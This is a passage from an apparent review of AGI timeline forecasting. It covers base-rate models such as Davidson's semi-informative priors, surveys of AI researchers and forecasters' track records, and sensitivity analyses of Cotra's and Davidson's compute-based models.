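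Davidson chose p by comparing AGI with several groups of cases. He thought the most relevant group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build. He listed 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Because the list left out failures, he discounted it and assumed a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives a p of 1/300. The data on notable mathematical conjectures are better, and give each about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year, but conjectures resemble AGI least. Developments that transformed work and society are so rare that they suggest a p below 1/130. Davidson called all these arguments weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

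A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson therefore tried a version in which AGI needs two independent capabilities, keeping the chance of success in the first century at 25%. This moved probability from the early years to later ones and raised the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 5.4%. But if three independent requirements had all remained unmet since 1956, even Laplace's generous starting point would give less than 1%. Evidence about how much work remains can therefore change the estimate a great deal, and Davidson deliberately excluded it.

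### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2020, when many thousands did. In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. Davidson used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required.

He set the value of each trial so that a field growing 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as before. AI research was growing about 11% a year, judging by published papers, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 past years become 159 and the 16 future years become 40, and the formula gives 40/498, or 8%.

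In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run so far. To compare compute with research effort, Davidson used the 44-fold efficiency gain that Hernandez and Brown had found in image classifiers. That gain is about five and a half doublings, and he estimated that total research effort had doubled once in the same period. He therefore treated five doublings of compute as equal to one doubling of effort, which makes each doubling of compute equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary years.

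By 2020, the largest run used about 59 doublings more compute than a dollar could buy in 1956, equivalent to 193 years of failure. Davidson's assumptions about prices and spending imply 11 to 21 more doublings by 2036, and he calculated probabilities of 7% and 13% for AGI by that year. He raised his central estimate to 15% after adding versions based on brains and evolution. Some of these start counting so late that few failures have accumulated.

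| What counts as a trial | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate, Davidson gave each kind of trial a weight of 30% and kept 10% for AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights to account for the failures up to 2020, which reduced the weight of versions that predicted AGI sooner. This gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

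### Counting insights and economic phases

Epoch AI's review includes two other base-rate models. The insights-based model, to which Epoch's staff gave little weight, assumes that AGI needs an unknown number of fundamental discoveries. Its builders counted discoveries at least as important as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the running total since 1945. They modeled the number required with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of needing more than c times the number found so far is c^(−α).

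An α of 0.25 roughly reproduces the model's results. At that value, there is an even chance that AGI needs more than 16 times as many insights as people have already found, which would take over a thousand years at a steady pace. Epoch AI lists the model's forecast as an 8% chance by 2050, with a median after the year 3000. These dates assume a constant rate of insights. They are too early if researchers found the easiest insights first, and too late if a larger field finds them faster. The model also leaves out the effect of larger training runs, which have produced much of AI's recent progress.

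The phase-change model builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson, who divided history into periods of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster economic growth than the one before. The world economy doubled about nine times during the foraging period and seven or eight times during the farming period, and it has already doubled about ten times in the industrial period. The model estimates when the next period will begin, and a forecaster then has to judge how likely AI is to be involved.

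Suppose phases last eight doublings on average, the economy doubles every 25 years, and the chance of a new phase does not depend on how long the current one has lasted. The chance of a new phase within 25 years is then about 12%. If AI is the cause in two cases out of three, the chance of a new phase caused by AI is about 8%. If phase lengths instead follow a Pareto distribution, the longer a phase has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue, so the forecast dates are later. Epoch's summary gives 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100. The model depends on the assumption that the same process produces each change of phase, and two completed phases are too few to test it.

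### Which cases are comparable

There is no neutral way to choose the comparison cases, which statisticians call the reference class. Davidson's reviewers suggested several alternatives. One was ancient ambitions such as immortality or turning lead into gold, which would make AGI look remote. Another was the time from the first idea of a technology to a working version, which was about a century for computers but more than two thousand years for flight.

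Forecasts of economic growth depend heavily on which period of history supplies the base rate. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, income per person in the richest countries has grown about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of acceleration. Judged against that period, a forecast that AI will push world growth above 30% a year looks absurd. But growth rates have risen greatly over the past 10,000 years, so another large increase would not be unusual in that longer history.

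A comment on Davidson's forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* proposes counting people instead of years. If the number of people who think about when AI will arrive grows exponentially until it does, about half of them will live through the last doubling, so anyone thinking about it now is probably close to AI's arrival. This argument would have given an equally short forecast, measured in doublings, at every earlier stage. It also assumes that interest keeps growing until the goal is reached, which was not true of alchemy.

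A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's method, raised a more basic objection, arguing that the method is useless because AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. Davidson's rule does not really need a clear-cut first trial, because setting the first-trial probability at 1/300 is equivalent to giving a new research field a 25% chance of reaching its main goal within a century. The 25% is still a guess, but people can compare it with the history of other fields.

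The comparisons are also too coarse to separate similar milestones. Davidson acknowledged that a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI might not have changed his choice of p. The method therefore helps little in estimating how many years separate an Automated Coder from an AI that can do every office job.

### Base rates after six more years of progress

Davidson wrote that his method is of little use when more direct evidence is reliable enough, such as measurements of how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. In 2021, he thought his near-term probabilities were too high given the direct evidence that AI systems were still so far from AGI. Assuming no AGI by 2025 lowered his estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%.

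No AI met his definition by then, but AI improved a great deal. In the calendar-year version, the six years from 2020 to 2026 only reduce the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, and the result would be the same if AI had made no progress since GPT-3.

The compute version's forecast depends on the growth of training runs, but not on what the models can do. Davidson's lower projection implied that the largest run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 had nearly reached that by July 2025, with an estimated 5 × 10^26. If compute grows another thousandfold by 2036, the formula gives a probability of about 6% for the period after Grok 4. This is slightly less than the original 7% because the rapid growth so far also added many failed trials.

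Epoch AI reports that by early 2023 Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record, had moved its AGI dates much earlier, largely because it had shifted from outside-view models, which rely on base rates, to inside-view models.

Base rates still show how much evidence a short forecast needs. With p at 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2027 and 2029 is 3/373, or 0.8%. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about 120 times as likely if AGI arrives in those years as if it does not. With p at 1/100 and a start in 2000, the factor is about 40. Rapid progress on software and mathematics is strong evidence against AGI being centuries away. It is much weaker evidence for 2029 over 2040, because we would expect similar progress in 2026 either way. Someone confident of a date within three years therefore needs an argument about the remaining steps, such as one based on a measured feedback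 loop in AI research.

Base rates are also useful if current methods might stall and AGI might need discoveries nobody has foreseen. Trends in compute and benchmarks would then be little help in predicting the date. Suppose a forecaster gives this case a 30% chance and applies the 1/300 rule to it. The rule gives only a 17% chance of AGI between 2027 and 2100, so this case puts about a quarter of the forecast's total probability on AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The rule is probably too pessimistic here, because even stalled AI systems would leave researchers with far better tools than they had in 1956.

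## Surveys, forecasters and their record

In the example just given, the 30% chance that current methods stall has to come from somebody's judgment, as do many inputs to the models in earlier sections. Surveys, expert panels and prediction platforms collect such judgments directly, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Who answers

AI Impacts, a research project under Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. Its latest survey, in December 2024, went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues the year before. Portfolio.hu reports that 2,052 people (10%) replied, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026, but the survey predates every model released in 2025 and 2026.

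The table lists the median dates alongside survey sizes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2022 and 2023 dates for all occupations come from Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart's paper on the 2023 survey.

| Survey | Respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | see below |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
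| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (the "every task" column) fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. The passage of time accounts for eight years of that 27-year drop, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared in that interval, but AI Impacts also began inviting authors from six venues instead of two, so part of the shift could be due to the new respondents.

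A 10% response rate is about normal for such a long mailing list, according to an analysis that AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites. But people who reply may think differently from those who don't. To limit this, AI Impacts pays respondents, sends reminders and describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023 it also checked who had not replied, and found that researchers with a first degree from Asia had replied 84% as often as average. Those who did reply expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents did. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less. Both gaps probably make the median forecast slightly too late. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and would treat them as rough estimates.

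Surveys have used the term "high-level machine intelligence" for different standards. In an older poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a 50% chance of it around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. These dates resemble those of the latest AI Impacts survey, but Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much easier standard than the AI Impacts one, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

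Forecasts can depend as much on who is asked as on which event they are asked about. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the year's AI progress. Epoch AI describes the 421 who took part as mostly junior, with short timelines and serious worries about catastrophe. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, twelve years before the median in the AI Impacts survey, which used the same definition and ran at almost the same time.

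The newest poll is the least rigorous. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. The poll defined AGI loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Yet 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery. Since 66% thought it existed or was at most five years away, at least 18% must hold both views. Some of them may expect the discovery soon, but others may not have thought the two answers through. Even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

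The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record of forecasting world politics. The public is the most cautious group. Portfolio.hu reports that it expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts. The median member of the public thought that generative AI would assist with 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts expected 18%. The experts expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI labs did.

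Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has no fixed sample or response rate. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed dates from about 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. Small teams such as Samotsvety admit only people with strong records, though those records cover only questions that have already resolved.

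| Who forecast, and when | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Digest respondents, about January 2025 | The same | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Its demanding version of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
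| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that expert forecasts have moved from mid-century toward the near term over five years. But Metaculus dates have at times moved later while other forecasts moved earlier, and Lifland and Kokotajlo write that their timelines lengthened during 2025, before the sharp shortening of 2026.

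### The effect of wording

In the AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines doing every occupation is 56 years later than the median date for every task. This is odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, so the gap can't be due to asking a more sceptical group. The gap is almost three times as large as the shift in the median over eight years of AI progress.

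Some of the gap may come from differences in the instructions and preceding questions. Only the version about tasks includes an instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major disruption. The version about occupations follows a series of questions on particular jobs, which may bring specific obstacles to mind. Respondents may also think of physical work when asked about "occupations" but overlook it when asked about "tasks".

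Another possible explanation is that respondents estimate when the technology will be adopted, although the survey asks when it will be feasible. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the milestone as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists read it that way, many respondents probably do too, and the later date would partly be a forecast of what employers and regulators will do. The survey's organisers do not know how much each explanation contributes.

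AI Impacts asks about each milestone in two ways. It asks half the respondents how likely the milestone is by certain years, and the other half in which year it reaches certain probabilities. It then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average passes 50%. Respondents disagree a great deal, which that single year doesn't show. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the survey data, recommends saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

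The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer for full automation of labour was a 10% chance within 50 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 200. Because AI Impacts keeps its wording nearly identical between surveys, changes over time are more trustworthy than the dates. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for tasks moved 17 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier. Researchers clearly came to expect automation sooner, but we can't tell from these surveys whether they expect it in the 2040s or the 2090s.

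### Benchmark forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast for 2042 yet, but many forecasters have also answered questions about the next year or two. The AI Digest survey asked forecasters to predict the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. One of them, RE-Bench, consists of open-ended machine-learning problems on which human experts score 1. Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer use.

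| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The others look worse when judged by the predicted gain instead of the final score. On Cybench, the median forecaster expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Some respondents had assumed companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would make their models look dangerous.

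The forecast of 88% for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and faulty problems in the benchmark may be part of the reason. Epoch AI doubted this at the time because it estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark, which would put 88% close to or above the highest score a model could legitimately reach. That limit was not strict, though, since models had between them solved 87% of the problems.

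Better-known forecasters did worse on similar questions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he had joined in August 2025. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

His own forecasts were higher than most, but two of them were still far too low. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch corrected many of the test's problems in between, which may explain part of the later jump, but AI had already passed his 2026 figure on the old version, a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best score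 had reached 53% a year earlier.

The AI Digest respondents, forecasting more than half a year before Todd, had predicted 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd had more recent information and a later deadline, yet gave a lower number. He explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also hadn't appreciated how scores move along an S-curve. In log odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, but he had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

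Most of the panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd's forecast of six hours seemed on track in October.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors on mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated long-term dangers and also answered shorter-term questions. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

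The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 contains a larger error. Its median respondent expected AI to first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, which could take years, so the size of the error is provisional. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such rapid progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

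The 2054 date also fits badly with the survey's median of 2042 for machines that outperform people at every task. Both dates could be right, because machines could be better than every mathematician and still need years to solve a problem that no mathematician has solved. But the twelve-year gap suggests that respondents answered each question separately, without a consistent view of how AI would develop.

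### Revenue, risk and the wider economy

Revenue has grown faster than nearly everyone predicted. The median AI Digest respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey contributed to the error by giving an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecaster's growth rate to the correct figure would have given a forecast of nearly $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold in a year.

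Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. They expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies together may instead turn out too high, though he expects the result to fall within his stated range.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three rose. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. The three forecasts average 0.26, no better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three related questions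 are far too few to judge anyone by.

Some forecasts were too high. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. But AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% that most of the panel had expected.

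### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* predicted much faster progress than any of these groups. Its creators later estimated that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the pace they had predicted, but that figure averages very uneven results. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion. They expected the leading company to reach a valuation of $500 billion in June, and it did so in October.

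The grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but 66% as fast as in the published graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also chose to take the mean and median over categories of prediction. Using the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew mostly as expected.

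The choice affects when the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, would end. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027, and at 84%, in about mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a later end, between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they think growth in compute and staff will slow.

Events in 2026 brought the scenario closer to reality in some respects. In the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He also points out that it describes the course its creators thought most likely, but that their median dates were later. Slower progress than in the scenario is therefore roughly what they expected, and doesn't by itself count against the probabilities they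 gave.

### Company leaders

Company leaders can see models that nobody outside has used, but they also have a financial interest in optimism. Todd concludes that they were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

A failed prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits this rule closely. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic, one of the heaviest users of AI for coding, reported that AI was writing just over 80% of its code in May 2026, fourteen months later. The prediction was wrong by its deadline, and less accurate still for the software industry as a whole, but a forecaster who had dismissed it as hype would have been further off.

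Company leaders' forecasts are hard to score fairly. Panel members answer fixed questions with numbers, whereas executives make remarks in interviews, often without a probability or a clear test, so whoever grades them has to choose which remarks to count.

### From short-term accuracy to AGI dates

The AI Digest survey allows a direct test of whether people who forecast benchmarks well deserve more trust on AGI. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher FrontierMath scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer one group's AGI dates to the other's.

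Two people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about how close a high score brings AI to doing real jobs, and it would remain even if both predicted next year's scores perfectly.

It would also be a mistake to correct a panel's AGI date in proportion to its past errors. The Olympiad medal took three-eighths of the time experts expected. Multiplying the wait until their median AGI date of 2050 by the same fraction would give 2035. Superforecasters were further off on the Olympiad, so the same correction would move their date from 2047 to about 2031. The group with the larger error would end up with the earlier date. Mathematical ability is also only a small part of what the Forecasting Research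 Institute's definition of AGI requires. Still, the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. It would be reasonable to move the panel's date earlier, but the record does not determine by how much.

The many misses of 2025 and 2026 are also less independent than they look. Anyone who assumed that AI would return to its slower trend from before 2024 was bound to be too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons all at once. If n errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

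n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8, and no number of questions is worth more than two. People who extrapolated the fast trend look best in this period whether or not they had good reasons for expecting it to last. If it slows, they will all be wrong together.

Superforecasters' caution has proved more accurate about jobs and economic output than about benchmarks. Their economic record is more relevant to dates for Transformative AI than to dates for an Automated Coder. But that record is mixed. They underestimated revenue, and the forecast of no visible economic effect by 2026 was easy to get right and was made by nearly everyone, including people who expect AGI within five years.

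Better evidence would come from questions about the next year or two on which the two camps disagree. For example, Lifland and Erdil could predict what share of month-long projects at an AI company AI will complete without human help by the end of 2027. We would learn more about their AGI dates from the result than from another score on a mathematics test. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data on AI's effects outside benchmarks, partly because forecasters had little to extrapolate from.

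## Which assumptions move the date

New data improve a forecast most when they concern an input that strongly affects the date. Forecasters look for such inputs with sensitivity analysis, changing a model's inputs and recording how much its output changes.

### How to test a model's inputs

The simplest way to see which assumptions move the date is to change one input at a time. Suppose effective compute has to grow by 12 orders of magnitude to reach a milestone, and it grows 3.6-fold a year. Dividing 12 by log10(3.6), which is 0.556, gives a wait of 21.6 years. Raising the gap to 13 orders of magnitude adds 1.8 years. If the gap stays at 12 but growth rises to 10.7-fold a year, the wait falls to 11.7 years, and an extra order of magnitude then adds about one year.

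Estimates of the requirement differ by much more than a factor of ten, so these numbers don't show that growth matters far more than the requirement. A fairer test is to vary each input across the whole range the forecaster finds plausible, for instance from its 10th percentile to its 90th.

Changing one input at a time misses combinations, such as a low requirement together with fast growth. Forecasters include these by running many simulations with every input drawn at random, as the AI Futures Project does. The spread of the resulting dates reflects the combined uncertainty in all the inputs, but does not show which input contributes most.

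Forecasters can work that out by dividing up the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. An input's share is the fraction of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster learned that input's true value. The table gives these shares for the example above, using invented standard deviations and splitting growth into algorithmic progress and physical compute. The calculation treats the inputs as independent and their effects as roughly linear.

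| Input | Standard deviation | Effect on the wait | Share of variance | Share if algorithmic progress is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 2 orders of magnitude | 3.6 years | 41% | 77% |
| Algorithmic progress | 0.1 orders of magnitude a year | 3.9 years | 47% | 0% |
| Growth of physical compute | 0.05 orders of magnitude a year | 1.9 years | 12% | 23% |

Fixing an uncertain input at one value makes the forecast overconfident and hides the input's importance. In the last column, the forecaster has entered a single number for algorithmic progress instead of a range. The standard deviation of the wait falls from 5.6 years to 4.1, although the forecaster has no new evidence. The requirement now seems to cause most of the uncertainty, so a forecaster who trusted this result would focus further research on brains.

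### The growth rate in Cotra's forecast

A flaw in Cotra's model was that it gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used single values for how fast algorithms would improve and how fast computing would get cheaper. She discussed which inputs mattered most and gave readers an interactive version where they could change them. Her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median in a typical forecast today, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's retrospective.

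Alexander compares the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra expected with the 10.7-fold yearly growth in later data from Epoch AI. The example above uses these rates and his figure of 12 orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, effective compute would grow by that much by 2042 at the slower rate and by 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's actual median was a decade later than 2042 because growth in her model slowed as spending on training runs neared the limit she had set.

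On Alexander's figures, Cotra underestimated both algorithmic progress and the growth of physical compute, and each error can be corrected separately. Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which she assumed was about 1.3-fold a year and Alexander puts at threefold. Her total for effective compute was 3.6-fold a year, and dividing it by 1.3 leaves about 2.8-fold for physical compute. Alexander's figure for physical compute alone is, coincidentally, also 3.6-fold.

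| Correction | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| Physical compute only | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3× | 13.1 |
| Both | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the forecast date 8.5 years earlier, and correcting physical compute alone moves it 3.7 years earlier. Correcting both moves it 9.9 years earlier, less than the sum of 12.2, because the two corrections remove some of the same years.

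Cotra warned readers that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which gave a halving time of 16 months. She also drew on Katja Grace's 2013 study of six fields, but only through someone else's summary, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

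She then lengthened the halving time to two to three and a half years, because researchers had improved image classifiers by working directly on a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet test a method on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were reasonable but made the estimate worse. Keeping the unadjusted 16 months, or about a 1.7-fold improvement a year, would have given a wait of 18 years instead of 21.6. The remaining error of about five years came from relying on that old image test, where algorithms improved much more slowly than at the frontier of AI.

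Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model about two years after her report, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). He argued that the halving times should be distributions that change over time, not fixed numbers. His best-guess version gave a median of 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
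| Halving time for algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Halving time for the price of compute | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | about a third | a tenth |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn's best guess is that algorithms improve 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, still far below threefold, so much of his earlier date must have come from other changes. He assumed that a transformative model would perform about a thirtieth as much computation as Cotra had assumed. In her formula for the network anchors, training compute rises with the 1.8th power of that amount, so his change lowers the requirement by 2.7 orders of magnitude. At 3.6-fold growth a year, this alone moves the date almost five years earlier. Because he changed several inputs together,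 his new median alone does not show which of them mattered.

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the model's conclusion depended mostly on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing. If the price keeps falling for long enough, almost any amount of computing will eventually be affordable. Commenters on his critique calculated that about three orders of magnitude more compute raise the model's probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and about four more orders of magnitude raise it to 78%. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside, noting how little work supported the model's estimate of it. Alexander thinks he picked the wrong input but was right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses.

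In a third test, someone put forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model and found that a different input made the largest difference, namely how quickly spending on training would double. The tournament covered only some of the inputs, so this test could not rank them all. All three results can be correct, because an input's rank depends on which alternative values one tries. The true rate of algorithmic progress turned out to be far outside Cotra's range, which none of these people could have known in advance.

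Dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the median, as Alexander points out, because the median was already close to that anchor, but it greatly narrows the spread. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, which is nine years of growth at 3.6-fold a year, or about five years at 10.7-fold. Nine years is nearly as large as the shift from correcting the growth rate. The compute requirement was therefore still one of the two inputs that mattered most, even though the odd anchors cancelled out in the median.

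### Crox's rerun of Davidson's model

Alexander supports his account with John Crox's 2025 rerun of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. The milestone is full automation of the economy. Crox changed two things, separately and together, which shows how much each contributed.

| Inputs changed | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| How much research AI could already automate | 2032 |
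| Both | late 2028 |

For growth, Crox replaced 2.5-fold a year with about 12-fold, while Alexander compares 3.6-fold with 10.7-fold. The higher figures differ because Crox and Alexander estimated the growth of training compute differently before multiplying it by threefold algorithmic progress. Crox used Epoch AI's direct measurement of four- to fivefold a year, while Alexander multiplied separate growth rates for spending, prices and the length of training runs to get 3.6-fold. Crox's lower figure, 2.5-fold, is what the interactive version of Davidson's model produced with its original settings, which capped the share of the world's chips used for training, so physical compute grew only about 25% a year after 2029. Alexander's lower figure, also 3.6-fold, is the product of the growth rates that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson.

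The other change lowered the compute required for full automation. Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute to train. Davidson's model assumes that automating all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1% of them. Working upward from 2.5%, Crox got about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for full automation, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's original 10^36.

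The number of years each change saves depends on which is made first. Faster growth saves about six years with the old requirement and four with the lower one. Lowering the requirement saves eight years at the old growth rate and six at the faster rate. Averaging over both orders gives five years for growth and seven for the requirement.

This does not fit Alexander's conclusion that algorithmic progress accounted for the whole shift. He writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch's numbers, but the new growth rates alone gave late 2034. The rest of the shift came from the 2.5% estimate, which Crox called the more debatable change. Crox based that estimate on test results from short research tasks and a comparison with what researchers might pay for AI tools, rather than on a direct measurement of automation.

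Crox also varied several inputs together. In his aggressive scenario, AI could do 10% of research tasks in 2024, the distance from 1% to 100% was 4.5 orders of magnitude, and growth did not slow. This gave full automation by the end of 2026. In his conservative scenario, AI could do 1% of tasks in 2024, the distance was eight orders of magnitude, and growth slowed sharply, which gave a date around 2035. The average date across his scenarios was 2030.

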